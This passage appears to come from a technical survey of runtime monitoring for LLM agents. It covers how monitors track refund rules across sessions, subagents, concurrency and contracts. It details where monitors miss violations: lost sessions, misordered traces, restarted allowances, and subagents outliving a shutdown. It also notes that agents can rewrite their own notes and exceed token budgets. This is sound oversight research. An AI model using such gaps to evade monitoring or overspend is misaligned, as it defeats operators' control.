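Instead of a state, a monitor can store the part of the rule that remains to be satisfied. This technique, called formula progression, rewrites the formula after each event. After Monday's refund, R3 becomes "no further refund" and R2 becomes "a confirmation must come, and every later refund needs one too". R1 becomes "true" after the approval, so nothing remains to check. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024) prove in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* that progression gives the correct three-valued verdicts, provided the program that simplifies the rewritten formulas is powerful enough. Xiao and colleagues use progression in their monitor and point out that it may report a violation later than the earliest possible moment, because the formula must first simplify to "false".

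The remaining formula has a practical advantage over a numbered state because a person can read it. "No further refund on this order" makes sense as an instruction for Tuesday's session even if a different monitor takes over. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) divides rules the same way. The past part uses the observed history to determine which requirements apply now, and the future part tests predicted continuations against those requirements.

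Neither a state nor a formula is enough for numeric limits. Suppose the shop allows at most $100 in refunds per order, and the agent refunds $60 on Monday and another $60 on Tuesday. The formula, G(total ≤ 100), doesn't change after Monday's refund, so everything the monitor has to store is in the running total. Xiao and colleagues keep such counters outside the machine so that the machine stays finite. In their definition, a session starts with an empty event history, a set of initial context values (such as the caller's identity) and a set of initial counters. If Tuesday's total starts at zero, the monitor allows the second refund. Starting it at Monday's final value lets the monitor block that refund before the agent pays it.

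When a total can go down, each session's net change is not enough to check it. Suppose a session refunds $80 and then reverses the refund. Its net change is zero, but if the order had already received $60 in refunds, the total briefly reached $140. A checker can handle this by summarising each recorded session with its net change d and the highest running total m it reaches, counted from zero at the start of the session. The summaries (d₁, m₁) and (d₂, m₂) of two consecutive sessions combine into (d₁ + d₂, max(m₁, d₁ + m₂)). The number of possible summaries no longer has a fixed bound, but each is still only two numbers.

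Counters must also reflect what the agent actually did. In Xiao and colleagues' framework, the monitor evaluates a proposed call together with its counter updates and rolls both back if it rejects the call. Without the rollback, a refund that the monitor blocked on Monday would use up Tuesday's limit.

The stored state is only meaningful for the rule that produced it. *Adventures in Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) observes that requirements may change from one phase of a system's deployment to the next. Suppose the shop raises its limit from one refund to two after Monday's session. The old machine stored "violated" for an order with two refunds and for an order with three, but only three refunds break the new rule. The monitor has to replay Monday's events to tell the two cases apart, so the shop should keep the log even if the state is enough for everyday checks.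 The harness should also store the state outside the agent's notes, because the agent can rewrite them.

### Which sessions belong together, and in what order

A monitor that loads a stored state has to know which state to load. *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring* (2011) gives a general account in which events carry parameters, such as an order number. The monitor divides the trace into slices, one for each parameter value, and gives each slice its own verdict. For the refund rules, the slice for order 17 would contain every event about that order from any session, and the monitor would keep one state per order. This also solves the problem of the assistant that always has some refund unconfirmed, because each order still reaches a point where nothing is pending.

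Choosing the wrong key causes errors in both directions. If the key is too narrow, such as the session identifier, the monitor splits one order's trace and makes the errors in the table of rules. If the key is too broad, such as the customer, it mixes several orders and the errors are reversed. An approval for one order then seems to permit a refund on another, so the monitor can miss a violation of R1. A confirmation for one order can hide a missing confirmation for another, which is a missed violation of R2. For R3 the mixture produces the false alarm already seen with two orders. (Existing tools differ in what keys they provide, as their documentation shows.)

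Missing keys are harder to handle than wrong ones. A lookup may return three orders, and a message to the customer may not mention an order number. Someone has to decide whether such an event belongs to several slices or to none, and R2 depends on that decision if the message is the confirmation.

The order of sessions matters for R1 and R2, but not for R3, which only counts refunds. If Tuesday's session comes before Monday's, the joined trace becomes "refund, confirm, approve, refund". This breaks R1 because the first refund comes before the approval, and R2 because no confirmation follows the last refund. Sorting sessions by the time they were saved could cause this mistake if Monday's record reached the server late.

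For the session that forks after the approval and has a refund in each branch, the monitor should apply the function for the shared part once, then the functions for the two branches. For R3, this correctly gives "violated". If each branch instead starts from its own copy of the state, each ends in "one refund" and passes.

### Sessions that overlap

The same failure occurs when two ordinary sessions run at the same time. Each monitor loads "no refund", detects one refund, and saves "one refund". The later save overwrites the earlier one with an identical value, so the record shows no sign of a problem. Composing the two session functions afterwards would detect the double payment, because R3 doesn't depend on order.

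For rules that depend on order, composing whole sessions can give the wrong answer whichever session goes first. Suppose two sessions work on the same file and each consists of "edit, close". The events happened in the order "edit, edit, close, close", which obeys the file rule. Placing either session first gives "edit, close, edit, close", where an edit follows a close, so the monitor raises a false alarm.

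Checking each session separately can also miss a violation. Suppose every refund must come directly after a check of the shop's balance, and two sessions each consist of "check, refund". The rule holds if one session finishes before the other starts. But if the events happen in the order "check, check, refund, refund", the second refund comes directly after the first refund instead of a check, so the agent pays it based on an outdated balance. If that agent had checked again just before paying, it would have seen a different balance, which database researchers call a non-repeatable read. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) includes this among the anomalies that arise when several language-model agents work on shared data. The paper's detector examines a completed history of operations, and a machine-checked proof shows that it finds every such anomaly and raises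 no false alarms.

Summaries of each session can't replace such a history because they don't preserve the sequence in which the two sessions' events alternated. The safest arrangement for overlapping sessions is a single monitor for each customer's order that receives events from all the sessions as they happen. The monitor must check a proposed refund and update its state in one step, or two refunds could both pass the check before either is recorded. This assumes that the events have a single sequence, which becomes doubtful when subagents run concurrently.

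### Sessions that are lost

When a session's record is missing, its function is unknown, but the monitor can continue by tracking every state the machine could have reached from the last known one. It then applies the next session's function to each of these states. If they all lead to the same verdict, the missing record doesn't affect it.

Suppose the agent worked on the order on Monday night and the record of that session was lost. The table shows the result after Tuesday's "refund, confirm" for different states before the loss.

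| Rule | Last known state | Possible states after the lost session | Possible states after "refund, confirm" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | approved | approved | approved | holds |
| R1 | waiting for approval | waiting, approved, violated | approved, violated | unknown |
| R2 | either state | nothing pending, confirmation pending | nothing pending | holds |
| R3 | one refund | one refund, violated | violated | fails |
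| R3 | no refund | no refund, one refund, violated | one refund, violated | unknown |

The monitor can still check R2 fully after the loss, because Tuesday's confirmation covers every earlier refund. The loss doesn't affect R1 if the monitor had already seen the approval. The monitor can no longer establish that the agent obeyed R3, but it can still prove a violation if it saw one refund before the gap and sees another after it. Other records may narrow down what happened during the gap. For example, if the payment service's ledger contains one refund from Monday night, the monitor can update its state for R3 exactly.

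However, the monitor must detect that a session is missing. If it just loads the last saved state, it treats the lost session as one in which nothing relevant happened. A lost approval then causes a false alarm for R1, and a lost refund can cause the monitor to miss a violation of R3. Numbering each order's sessions would reveal a gap, as would storing the previous session's identifier in each new record.

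A crash can cause a smaller loss of the same sort. If the harness saves the monitor state only when a session ends, and the session crashes just after the refund, Tuesday's monitor loads a state from before the payment. Saving the state after every event makes this less likely, but a crash may still come between the payment and the save. The harness can therefore record the planned refund before it makes the call. After a crash, that record would show that a refund may have happened, and the monitor could keep both possibilities open until someone checks the ledger.

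## Theory: where a subagent's events go in the trace

A stored monitor state gives the right verdict only if the monitor receives every event in order. With delegation, the monitor can miss events because a subagent acts in its own context, or receive them out of order because the subagent may act while its parent is still working. Suppose that on Tuesday the assistant pays the refund, starts a subagent to notify the customer, receives the subagent's report and closes the order. The subagent looks up the customer's address and sends the confirmation. A harness can place the subagent's two events in the trace in four ways, which don't all give the same verdict on R2 (every refund is later confirmed).

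| Placement | Tuesday's trace | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| One opaque call | refund, notify, close | fails |
| Spliced into the parent's sequence | refund, notify, lookup, confirm, close | holds |
| Nested between a call and its return | refund, call notify, lookup, confirm, return, close (with the call linked to the return) | holds on the full sequence, fails on the parent's own steps |
| Separate line linked by messages | parent: refund, send task, receive report, close; subagent: receive task, lookup, confirm, send report | holds in every order that the messages allow |

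### Opaque calls and spliced sequences

The opaque call matches what the parent's model receives. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends subagents for side tasks whose logs and search results would otherwise fill the main conversation. A monitor that reads this conversation can still check rules about delegation, for example that the assistant starts at most five subagents, or that every report contains a receipt number. It can't check what the subagent did. Here it raises a false alarm on R2, and if the subagent paid a second refund, it would miss the violation of R3 (at most one refund).

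A developer could fix R2 by counting "notify" as a confirmation whenever the subagent reports that the customer has been told. The verdict then depends on whether the report is true, which is reasonable only if the subagent has a contract, a stated guarantee about its behaviour.

Splicing puts the confirmation back, and R1, R2 and R3 all give the right verdict. But it removes the boundary between the two agents' work. For example, the rule G(notify → X close) requires the parent to close the order directly after notifying the customer. This rule holds on the opaque trace but fails on the spliced trace, because the subagent's lookup comes right after "notify", even though the parent itself did nothing between notifying and closing.

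Labelling each event with its agent's name helps until subagents start further subagents of the same type. A monitor then has to match each call with its own return, and a finite machine can't do this for unlimited nesting because it can't count an unlimited number of open calls. In practice, nesting may be limited. *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, from the documentation for the open-source harness OpenClaw, gives a maximum of five levels. A finite machine can handle five levels, but the formulas would be long and hard to read.

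### Nested words and CaRet

A nested word is a sequence of events with extra links from calls to their matching returns. Alur, Arenas and colleagues (2008), in *First-Order and Temporal Logics for Nested Words*, give three conditions for the links:

- A link goes from a call to a later return.
- Each call and each return has at most one partner.
- If a call comes before a return, at least one of the two has its partner between them or is the other's partner. This rules out crossing links.

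A call without a return is pending. In an agent's trace, this would be a subagent that is still running or has crashed.

CaRet, a logic for such sequences, has more than one meaning of "next". *A Temporal Logic of Nested Calls and Returns* (Alur, Etessami and Madhusudan, 2004) introduced it to check programs whose procedures call one another. The global next of an event is the event that follows it, as in LTL. The abstract next of a call is its matching return. For any other event, the abstract next is the following event, unless that following event is a return, in which case the current procedure is over and there is no abstract next. The caller of an event is the innermost call still open at that point.

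| Position | Event | Global next | Abstract next | Caller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refund | 2 | 2 | none |
| 2 | call notify | 3 | 5 | none |
| 3 | lookup | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | confirm | 5 | none | 2 |
| 5 | return | 6 | 6 | none |
| 6 | close | none | none | none |

Following global next from the refund gives the spliced trace, with a marker for the return. Following abstract next gives positions 1, 2, 5 and 6, which are the parent's own work with the subagent skipped. A nested trace therefore contains both of the simpler placements, and the rule determines which one applies. R2 holds with the ordinary F. With Fᵃ, which searches only the abstract path, G(refund → Fᵃ confirm) fails because the parent never sent a confirmation itself. This stricter rule requires the agent that pays a refund to also confirm it, which some shops may want.

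Abstract next can also state what must be true when a subagent returns. If "receipt" means that the returned result contains a delivery receipt, the rule is

G((call ∧ notify) → Xᵃ receipt).

The ordinary X would test the subagent's first event. Xᵃ receipt is false if the subagent never returns, so it also requires the subagent to finish. ¬Xᵃ ¬receipt requires a receipt only if the subagent returns. Alur, Etessami and Madhusudan use the same pair of formulas for total and partial correctness of a procedure.

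The caller operators follow the chain of open calls upwards. Suppose a payment subagent may run only on behalf of a billing subagent, and no web-browsing subagent may stand between them, since a web page could contain instructions planted by an attacker. With U⁻ for "until" along the chain of callers, the rule is

G((call ∧ payment) → (¬browsing U⁻ billing)).

The rule holds if billing starts the payment subagent directly. It fails if billing starts a browsing subagent that then starts the payment subagent, because the chain reaches "browsing" before "billing". A flat list of events doesn't record these chains.

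R2 is harder to express when it is limited to one subagent. Suppose every refund that a subagent pays needs a confirmation before that subagent returns, either from itself or from another subagent that it starts. The ordinary F is too lenient because it also accepts a confirmation after the return, and Fᵃ is too strict because it skips the deeper subagents. Alur, Arenas and colleagues give a rule of the same form for locking and unlocking, and believe, but haven't proved, that CaRet can't express it. They add a "within" operator, which evaluates a formula on one stretch of the trace, and propose a separate logic, NWTL, which can express every first-order property of nested words.

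These additions matter most for proving that all possible runs of a program obey a rule. For this task, NWTL takes exponential time in the size of the formula, and the versions with "within" take doubly exponential time. Someone checking a single recorded trace can instead cut out the events between the call and its return and apply the ordinary R2 to them.

Nesting requires the most recently started subagent to finish first. If a parent starts subagents A and B together and A returns before B, the order is "call A, call B, return A, return B". The links between calls and their returns cross, so this is not a nested word.

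### Two runs at once

One option is to record concurrent events in a single log, in the order they arrive. Suppose the assistant doesn't wait for the notifying subagent. While the subagent drafts and sends a confirmation of the first refund, the assistant looks up the order again and pays a second refund. The assistant's events are "lookup, refund" and the subagent's are "draft, confirm". There are six ways to merge them that keep each agent's events in order.

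| Merged order | R2 for the second refund |
|---|---|
| lookup, refund, draft, confirm | holds |
| lookup, draft, refund, confirm | holds |
| draft, lookup, refund, confirm | holds |
| lookup, draft, confirm, refund | fails |
| draft, lookup, confirm, refund | fails |
| draft, confirm, lookup, refund | fails |

Both agents do the same things in every row, so the verdict depends on which process was faster or whose clock was ahead. "Holds" is the more misleading verdict, because the subagent started before the second refund and was never told about it, so its message can't have been meant to cover that refund. R3 doesn't have this problem because it only counts refunds.

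A checker could try every merged order and report a verdict only when every order gives the same one. This works for short runs, but two runs of ten events each have 184,756 merged orders. The method also accepts a gap in information that the trace could have filled by recording which events were able to influence which others.

In *A Navigation Logic for Recursive Programs with Dynamic Thread Creation* (2023), Lakenbrink, Müller-Olm and colleagues give each thread of a program its own line instead of merging their events into one order. A link connects the event that starts a thread to the thread's first event. They argue that merged orders usually lose the relation between parent and child, and that a thread's behaviour mostly doesn't depend on what other threads are doing at the same moment. *CARET analysis of multithreaded programs* (2017) had already extended CaRet checking to programs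 that create threads as they run. The 2023 logic adds operators that move from a thread to the event that started it, or from that event to the new thread. One of its example rules allows only the main thread to start workers, and only when it has accepted a request.

In this logic, we can check R2 by following Tuesday's refund into the subagent, where the confirmation is. But if the subagent pays the refund and the parent confirms it after reading the report, no link leads from the subagent back to the parent, so the trace doesn't record that the confirmation came later. Delegation therefore needs links for the messages in both directions.

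### Causal Past Logic

Message sequence charts have such links. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) uses these charts to check decisions in ZipperGen, a framework for programming several agents together. Each agent's events are placed in order on a line, and each message links a sending event to a receiving event. A message that has not arrived yet has only a sending event. One event is in the causal past of another if a path along the lines and messages leads from the first to the second. If no path leads either way, the chart does not specify their order.

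The logic's main operator, @B, refers to the latest visible event of another agent, B. For an event e, this is the last event on B's line in e's causal past. The formula @B(φ) is true at e if φ is true at that event, and @B.x is the value of the variable x there. If no event of B is visible yet, @B(φ) is false. Two other operators look back along a single agent's line. The formula Y φ means that φ was true at the agent's previous event, and φ S ψ ("since") means that ψ was true at some event up to now and φ has been true at every later one.

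Monitors find the latest visible event with vector clocks. Each agent keeps a counter for every agent, including itself, of how many of that agent's events are in the causal past of the agent keeping the counter. It adds one to its own counter at every event and attaches all its counters to every message it sends. When it receives a message, it sets each counter to the larger of its current value and the value in the message, then adds one to its own counter. The table applies this to the assistant that pays a second refund without waiting. Each pair gives the number of visible parent events, then the number of visible subagent events.

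| Parent's event | Clock | Subagent's event | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| first refund | (1, 0) | receive task | (2, 1) |
| send task | (2, 0) | draft | (2, 2) |
| lookup | (3, 0) | confirm | (2, 3) |
| second refund | (4, 0) | send report | (2, 4) |
| receive report | (5, 4) | | |

At the confirmation, the subagent's clock counts two parent events, so the first refund (event 1) is visible and the second (event 4) is not, regardless of the order in which a merged log lists the events.

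Causal Past Logic can't state R2 directly because it can only refer to past events, but it can control the parent's decision to close the order. Suppose the task message contains the refund's number, the subagent stores that number as "confirmed" when it writes to the customer, and the parent stores the number of its newest refund as "latest". The parent may then close the order only if @notifier.confirmed = latest. After the report arrives, "confirmed" is 1 and "latest" is 2, so the order stays open until someone confirms the second refund.

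Bollig's own example is a code review. A TestRunner agent tests a patch, a Security agent scans it, and a Committer decides whether to merge it. For the tests, the condition is

@TestRunner.candidate = candidate ∧ @TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed).

The first half checks that the latest visible test state concerns the patch under discussion. The second requires a pass with no later failure or restart. When the TestRunner starts on a new patch, it sets its status to "pending", so an earlier patch's pass doesn't count. The Security agent has a matching condition.

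Suppose the tests pass and the Committer receives that result. Another test then fails, but the message reporting the failure is still in transit when the Committer decides whether to merge. The latest result the Committer has seen is the pass, so the condition is true and the merge goes ahead. A monitor that sorted all events by when they were sent would place the failure before the decision and block the merge.

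The causal verdict seems right for judging whether the Committer followed its rule, because the Committer had no information about the failure. But the merged patch still fails a test, so a team that wants to catch bad merges needs another check when the failure message arrives. Similarly, a shop that cares whether customers hear about refunds needs to check more than the information available to each agent.

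Bollig proves that right after an agent's monitor processes an event, its stored value for a formula is "true" exactly when the formula is true at that event. The main difficulty is handling a received message. The sender and receiver each have information about an initial stretch of a third agent's line, so their combined information covers the longer stretch, and taking the larger counter is correct. The same argument shows that an old message arriving late can't overwrite newer information.

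Lean has checked the theorem together with the definitions and the update procedure. The proof doesn't cover the Python code or the bounds on memory. The theorem also assumes that every influence between agents travels in a message carrying the monitor's data. If two subagents share a notes file, information can pass between them with no link in the chart. Giving the file its own line, with reads and writes as messages, would add the missing link.

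The monitor adds little overhead for small groups of agents. With four agents and the full code-review condition, Bollig measured 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and 1.2 kilobytes of extra data per message. In a separate test with 16 comparisons, increasing the number of agents from 2 to 32 raised the extra data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes and the time to process a received message from 0.15 to 0.56 milliseconds. The most demanding setting, with 8 agents, 128 comparisons and 128 variables, needed about 3 milliseconds and 58 kilobytes. These times exclude encoding and sending the messages, but they are small compared with a call to a language model, which usually takes seconds.

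Writing the conditions may be the harder part. Bollig asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to write two workflows from short descriptions, three times each. All six final versions gave the expected results, but in one run the model first put "since" outside the @ operator, which applied it to the wrong agent's history. The model found the mistake only through its own tests.

The fixed set of agents is a larger obstacle for delegation, because a parent usually starts subagents as it needs them. Bollig gives simultaneous reviews separate lines. If the number of subagents isn't known in advance, a harness would have to reserve spare lines or let the clocks grow during the run, which the proof doesn't cover. Either way, it also needs identifiers that link each subagent to its parent.

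### When a delegated trace ends

If the parent waits for the subagent, the subagent's part of the trace ends when it returns. But a parent can finish, or somebody can stop it, while its subagents keep running. Suppose the assistant starts the notifying subagent, closes the order and ends its session, and the confirmation goes out ten minutes later. A monitor that ends the trace when the parent ends falsely reports a violation of R2. If the subagent pays a second refund during those ten minutes, the monitor misses a violation of R3. Nested words can't represent this case, because the parent's run would end during the subagent's and the links would cross.

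Whether subagents outlive their parent depends on the system:

- OpenClaw lets subagents continue when the parent completes or times out, but an explicit stop aimed at the parent's run also cancels its subagents and their descendants.
- In L3M, an agent harness from Amazon, permission to start subagents comes in two strengths. According to Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, "drive" allows only subagents that end when the call that started them returns, whereas "persist" allows them to outlive it.
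- Temporal, a system for running long jobs, lets developers choose separately for each child. As Temporal's *Parent Close Policy* explains, when a parent completes, fails or times out, the system can leave the child alone, ask it to cancel, or terminate it by force, which is the default.

The safest option for a monitor is to end the trace only when every run in the tree has ended, meaning the parent, its subagents and everything they started. The monitor can still immediately report a final violation, such as a second refund, but a pass for R3 or an unmet obligation under R2 stays provisional until the last run ends.

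The drawback is that one stuck subagent can keep a trace open indefinitely. A crashed run may leave no end event. OpenClaw stops counting a run with no end time as active after two hours, or after the run's own time limit plus a short grace period if that is longer. It keeps counting the run if it can verify that something is still executing it or that it has a place in a queue. A monitor could use a similar limit, but it should be able to reopen the trace, because OpenClaw can resume interrupted subagents after a restart.

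The arrival of the subagent's report is also a poor marker of when its run ended. In OpenClaw, a report that can't reach the parent may wait for up to seven days before automatic delivery stops, and a successful run still counts as successful. The customer may already have the confirmation while the report is waiting.

Stopping the whole tree at once gives the trace a clear end. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), treats subagents that keep running after someone terminates their supervisor as a failure of control. It recommends that a shutdown signal pass down to every subagent, with time limits and caps on the number of subagents as a backup. L3M, as described by Eisenach and colleagues, removes the deepest subagents first and keeps each agent's log. The parent is removed last, so a monitor could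 use its removal as the end event.

R2 can still fail when the trace ends cleanly, however. If the shutdown reaches the notifying subagent before it has written to the customer, the trace ends with an unconfirmed refund and no agent left to confirm it. Temporal allows a separate policy for each child, so a shop could terminate a subagent that only does research but send the notifying subagent a cancellation request, which gives it a chance to finish the message first. If the shop lets the notifying subagent keep running instead, the monitor has to keep the trace open for it.

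## Theory: reasoning about a delegated run from its contract

A monitor often can't read a subagent's events. They may be in another company's system, or there may be too many. In the refund example, the monitor would see only "refund, notify, close", and R2 (every refund is later confirmed) would fail even if the customer had received the message. Assume-guarantee reasoning, a technique for verifying systems built from parts, replaces the missing events with a promise about them.

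### Meeting a contract

A contract pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee that the component gives when the assumption holds. For the notifying subagent, the assumption could be that the task message names a refund the shop has already paid. The guarantee could be that the subagent reports success only after sending the customer a confirmation of that refund. The reasoning then has three steps:

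1. When the parent delegates, the monitor checks the assumption on the parent's own trace. It looks for an earlier refund whose number is in the task message.
2. Somebody establishes separately that the subagent keeps the guarantee whenever the assumption holds. One such check can serve many runs, at least until the subagent's model or prompt changes.
3. When a report of success arrives, the monitor infers that the subagent sent a confirmation between the call and the report, and counts it for R2.

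If the subagent reports that the message bounced, the monitor can't infer a confirmation, and R2 stays currently violated.

Let M be the set of traces the subagent can produce, A the set of traces that satisfy the assumption, and G the set of traces that satisfy the guarantee. The subagent meets the contract if M ∩ A ⊆ G. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses the notation ⟨A⟩C⟨G⟩ to mean that a component C guarantees G under the assumption A.

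If the assumption is false, the condition allows the subagent to do anything. A notifying subagent that receives an empty task message could pay five refunds and still meet its contract. A prohibition such as "this subagent never pays a refund" should therefore have its own contract, with "true" as the assumption.

### Combining contracts

Bombardelli and Tonetta (2023) state the general composition rule in *Asynchronous Composition of LTL Properties over Infinite and Finite Traces*. If each component Mᵢ satisfies its property φᵢ, and φ₁, …, φₙ combined imply φ, then the components combined satisfy φ. In the refund example, the parent's property is that after every refund it calls the notifying subagent and eventually receives a report of success. The subagent's property is that each such report follows a confirmation sent during that call. These two properties together imply R2, so nobody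 has to examine the two agents' traces side by side.

The rule has side conditions:

- Something in the system must guarantee each assumption. If the parent forgets to put the refund's number in the task message, the subagent's guarantee doesn't apply. (Experiments have measured how often handoffs lose constraints.)
- Bombardelli and Tonetta require that any variable two components share be an output of one and an input of the other. Two subagents that both write the running total of refunds would violate this.
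- *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* makes a similar demand for events. In this 2026 paper, two contracts can be combined only if they cover disjoint sets of events.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) considers a chain in which agent A passes its output to agent B. If each agent satisfies its own contract, the chain satisfies the combined contract under four conditions. The output must have a type that B accepts. A's final state, together with a rule about the handoff, must imply B's precondition. B's policy must allow every action that A's policy allows. If A breaks a soft constraint and recovers, B must still be able to start from the resulting state.

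The condition on policies is awkward for delegation. If a parent agent may pay refunds but the subagent that sends notifications may not, the pair fails the condition, even though this is a sensible division of work. Bhardwaj needs the condition because the combined contract applies both policies to the whole chain. Applying each policy only to its own agent's actions would be simpler.

### Promises that depend on each other

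Suppose a payment subagent's contract requires it to pay a customer eventually if a notifying subagent eventually writes to the customer. The notifying subagent's contract requires it to write eventually if the payment subagent eventually pays. If both wait forever, both assumptions are false and neither subagent breaks its contract. The two contracts therefore don't imply that the customer is paid.

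Prohibitions can fail in the same way. Suppose the payment subagent promises to pay at most once if the notifying subagent never pays, and the notifying subagent promises never to pay if the payment subagent pays at most once. The payment subagent pays twice, and then the notifying subagent pays too. Both guarantees are violated, but both subagents meet their contracts under M ∩ A ⊆ G because each one's assumption was false.

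A stricter kind of contract solves this problem for prohibitions. It requires each subagent to keep its guarantee for at least one event longer than its assumption has held. The payment subagent's second payment then breaks its contract, because the notifying subagent hasn't paid anything yet. Before the first event, neither subagent has broken its guarantee. If neither has done so by event n, both assumptions have held so far, so both guarantees also hold through event n + 1. By induction, no finite beginning of the trace contains a violation. Since both guarantees are safety properties, the whole trace contains no violation either.

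The induction proves nothing about "eventually pay", because that promise is still unbroken after every event even if nobody ever pays. A deadline helps by turning the promise into a safety property. If both subagents must act by event 10, neither can have missed the deadline by event 9, so the stricter contract requires both to act.

Agents that choose at the same time need more care because neither can see the other's choice first. In an example by Adalat and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must choose 0. This rules out (1, 0), which may be the best outcome. If agent 2 commits to always choosing 0, agent 1 can safely choose 1.

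Adalat and colleagues check such commitments together. They turn each promise into a machine that detects its bad prefixes, and combine these machines with a finite model of the environment. They then give each agent a list of permitted actions, chosen so that no combination of actions from these lists leads to a violation. The method covers only safety properties and needs a sufficiently exact model of the environment. They contrast this method with earlier work that puts the agents in an order and lets each rely only on the guarantees of those before it. Delegation often has such an order already, because the parent establishes the assumption before the subagent starts.

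### A subagent that stops running

Bombardelli and Tonetta's method covers a subagent that crashes, or that waits in a queue and never runs again. Each component has a variable "run", which is true when the component takes a step, and a variable "end", which is true when it will never take another. While a component isn't running, its outputs stay fixed, but its inputs may change. A component's local trace consists of the positions in the global trace at which it runs, followed by one last state that contains only its outputs.

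They rewrite each local formula so that it can be checked on the global trace. For example, X φ (φ is true at the next event) becomes

X(state R (¬state ∨ φ′)),

where "state" marks the positions that belong to the component's local trace, R is "release", and φ′ is the rewritten φ. The new formula skips the positions at which only other components run. Bombardelli and Tonetta prove that the local trace satisfies the original formula exactly when the global trace satisfies the rewritten one. This would rescue the rule that the parent must close the order directly after notifying the customer, which failed on the spliced trace, because "next" now means the parent's own next step.

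If a component stops for good, the weak reading applies, which treats everything still pending as satisfied. A notifying subagent that promised to eventually send a confirmation therefore meets its contract even if it crashes before sending it. This reading preserves the part of the promise that the subagent did keep, such as not paying a refund, but the parent can no longer infer R2.

Bombardelli and Tonetta also add an end marker, Tail, so that tools made for infinite traces can check finite ones. Tail is false before the last position and true from there on. In the weak reading, X φ becomes Tail ∨ X φ′, so "next" is always satisfied at the last position.

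One way to recover R2 is to assume that the subagent will always get another turn, written G F run. Another is to add a component that acts when the subagent doesn't. In Bombardelli and Tonetta's example, one component keeps trying to send a message through a network. If it is still trying after a set number of steps, another component runs and reports a failure. This works even if the sender has crashed, because its output still indicates that it is trying. Every message is therefore eventually delivered or reported as failed. The shop could similarly run a watchdog program that alerts staff to any refund still unconfirmed after an hour.

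The method has two limits for agents. "End" depends on the future, so a live monitor can't tell whether a silent subagent has stopped for good or will resume, though someone replaying a finished log can. The weak reading also applies to the whole system, so the sender system still passes if everything stops with a message undelivered. Bombardelli and Tonetta accept this as a compromise because removing deadlocks takes a lot of work. The shop's final check of R2 should still use the neutral reading.

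### Splitting a budget

Limits on a total are the simplest promises to combine. Suppose the shop allows at most $100 in refunds on an order, and the parent gives subagent A a $60 allowance and subagent B a $40 allowance. If each stays within its allowance, the total can't exceed $100, and neither has to know what the other has spent. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) states the general principle as a conservation law. For every resource, such as money, tokens or web searches, the subagents' allowances must add up to no more than the parent's budget.

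The split is no longer sound if a subagent restarts with a fresh allowance. If A refunds $50 and crashes, and the harness restarts it with another $60, A could refund $110 in total.

| Event | Already refunded | Unspent allowances | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent starts A with $60 and B with $40 | $0 | $60 + $40 | $100 |
| A refunds $50 | $50 | $10 + $40 | $100 |
| A crashes and loses its allowance | $50 | $40 | $90 |
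| Wrong: A restarts with $60 | $50 | $60 + $40 | $150 |
| Right: A restarts with $10 | $50 | $10 + $40 | $100 |

After the wrong restart, the agents could refund $150 even though each run stays within its own allowance. The original argument covered two runs, but there are now three, and their allowances add up to $160.

To prevent this, the harness maintains the invariant that **the amount already refunded plus the unspent allowances of all running subagents never exceeds $100**. A refund moves money from an allowance to the amount already refunded, so the sum stays the same, and when a run ends, the sum stays the same or falls. So the harness only has to check the invariant when it starts or restarts a subagent. If a crash leaves it unclear whether a refund went through, the harness should count the money as refunded until that is settled.

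Ye and Tan let unused money return to a pool, from which the parent can fund other subagents. Their formula for the pool adds the initial reserve to the unspent allowances of all completed agents. It doesn't subtract money that has since been reallocated from the pool, so a harness that followed it literally could spend the same $10 twice, which the invariant above rules out.

Ye and Tan tested the law with three agents that researched 50 topics in turn, and found no violations. That result covers the allowances given to agents, but an agent can still use more than its allowance. In one trial, an agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. They explain that a harness gets a call's token count only after the call is complete, so it can stop the next call but not the one that exceeds the allowance. Refunds are easier to control because the harness can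 check the amount before it makes the payment.

R3 (at most one refund per order) is also a budget, but a budget of one can't be shared, so the parent has to give only one subagent the right to pay the refund.

### Narrowing delegated authority

An alternative to dividing an amount is to restrict which actions a subagent may take. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) treats a delegation as a contract with conditions, such as "expires in 10 seconds", and requires authority to narrow along a chain of delegations. If S₀ is the set of actions a user may take and Sᵢ is the set that the i-th agent in the chain may take, then S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂ and so on. For example, if an agent may edit a company's proposals but not its budgets, none of its subagents may edit the budgets either.

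Ibrahim and Li check this authority when an agent makes a request, because instructions in a prompt can't reliably stop an attack hidden in a document that the agent reads. They add the check to the organisation's existing access rules, and prove that it preserves those rules and authorises agents correctly. Their method relies on an access-control engine that evaluates every request, and on permission relationships that don't form loops.

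Narrowing is enough for rules that list permitted actions. For example, it can stop the notifying subagent from paying any refund. But it isn't enough for R3. If the parent gives two subagents permission to refund order 17, neither has more authority than the parent, but each can pay once, so the order can be refunded twice. For a rule like R3, the parent has to divide its allowance among the subagents instead of giving each one the full amount.

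*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) uses a number α between 0 and 1 to represent how much of a decision the parent transfers to a subagent. At 0 the subagent only recommends an action, and at 1 it acts alone. A learned program is meant to lower α in risky situations. Sun proves that giving safety more weight never makes the best delegation policy less safe, and that the method for finding this policy converges under standard smoothness assumptions. The method takes the set of safe decisions as an input and requires decisions to stay inside it with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This requirement is a constraint on the optimisation, so the paper doesn't show that actual subagents meet it. The paper contains no experiments yet.

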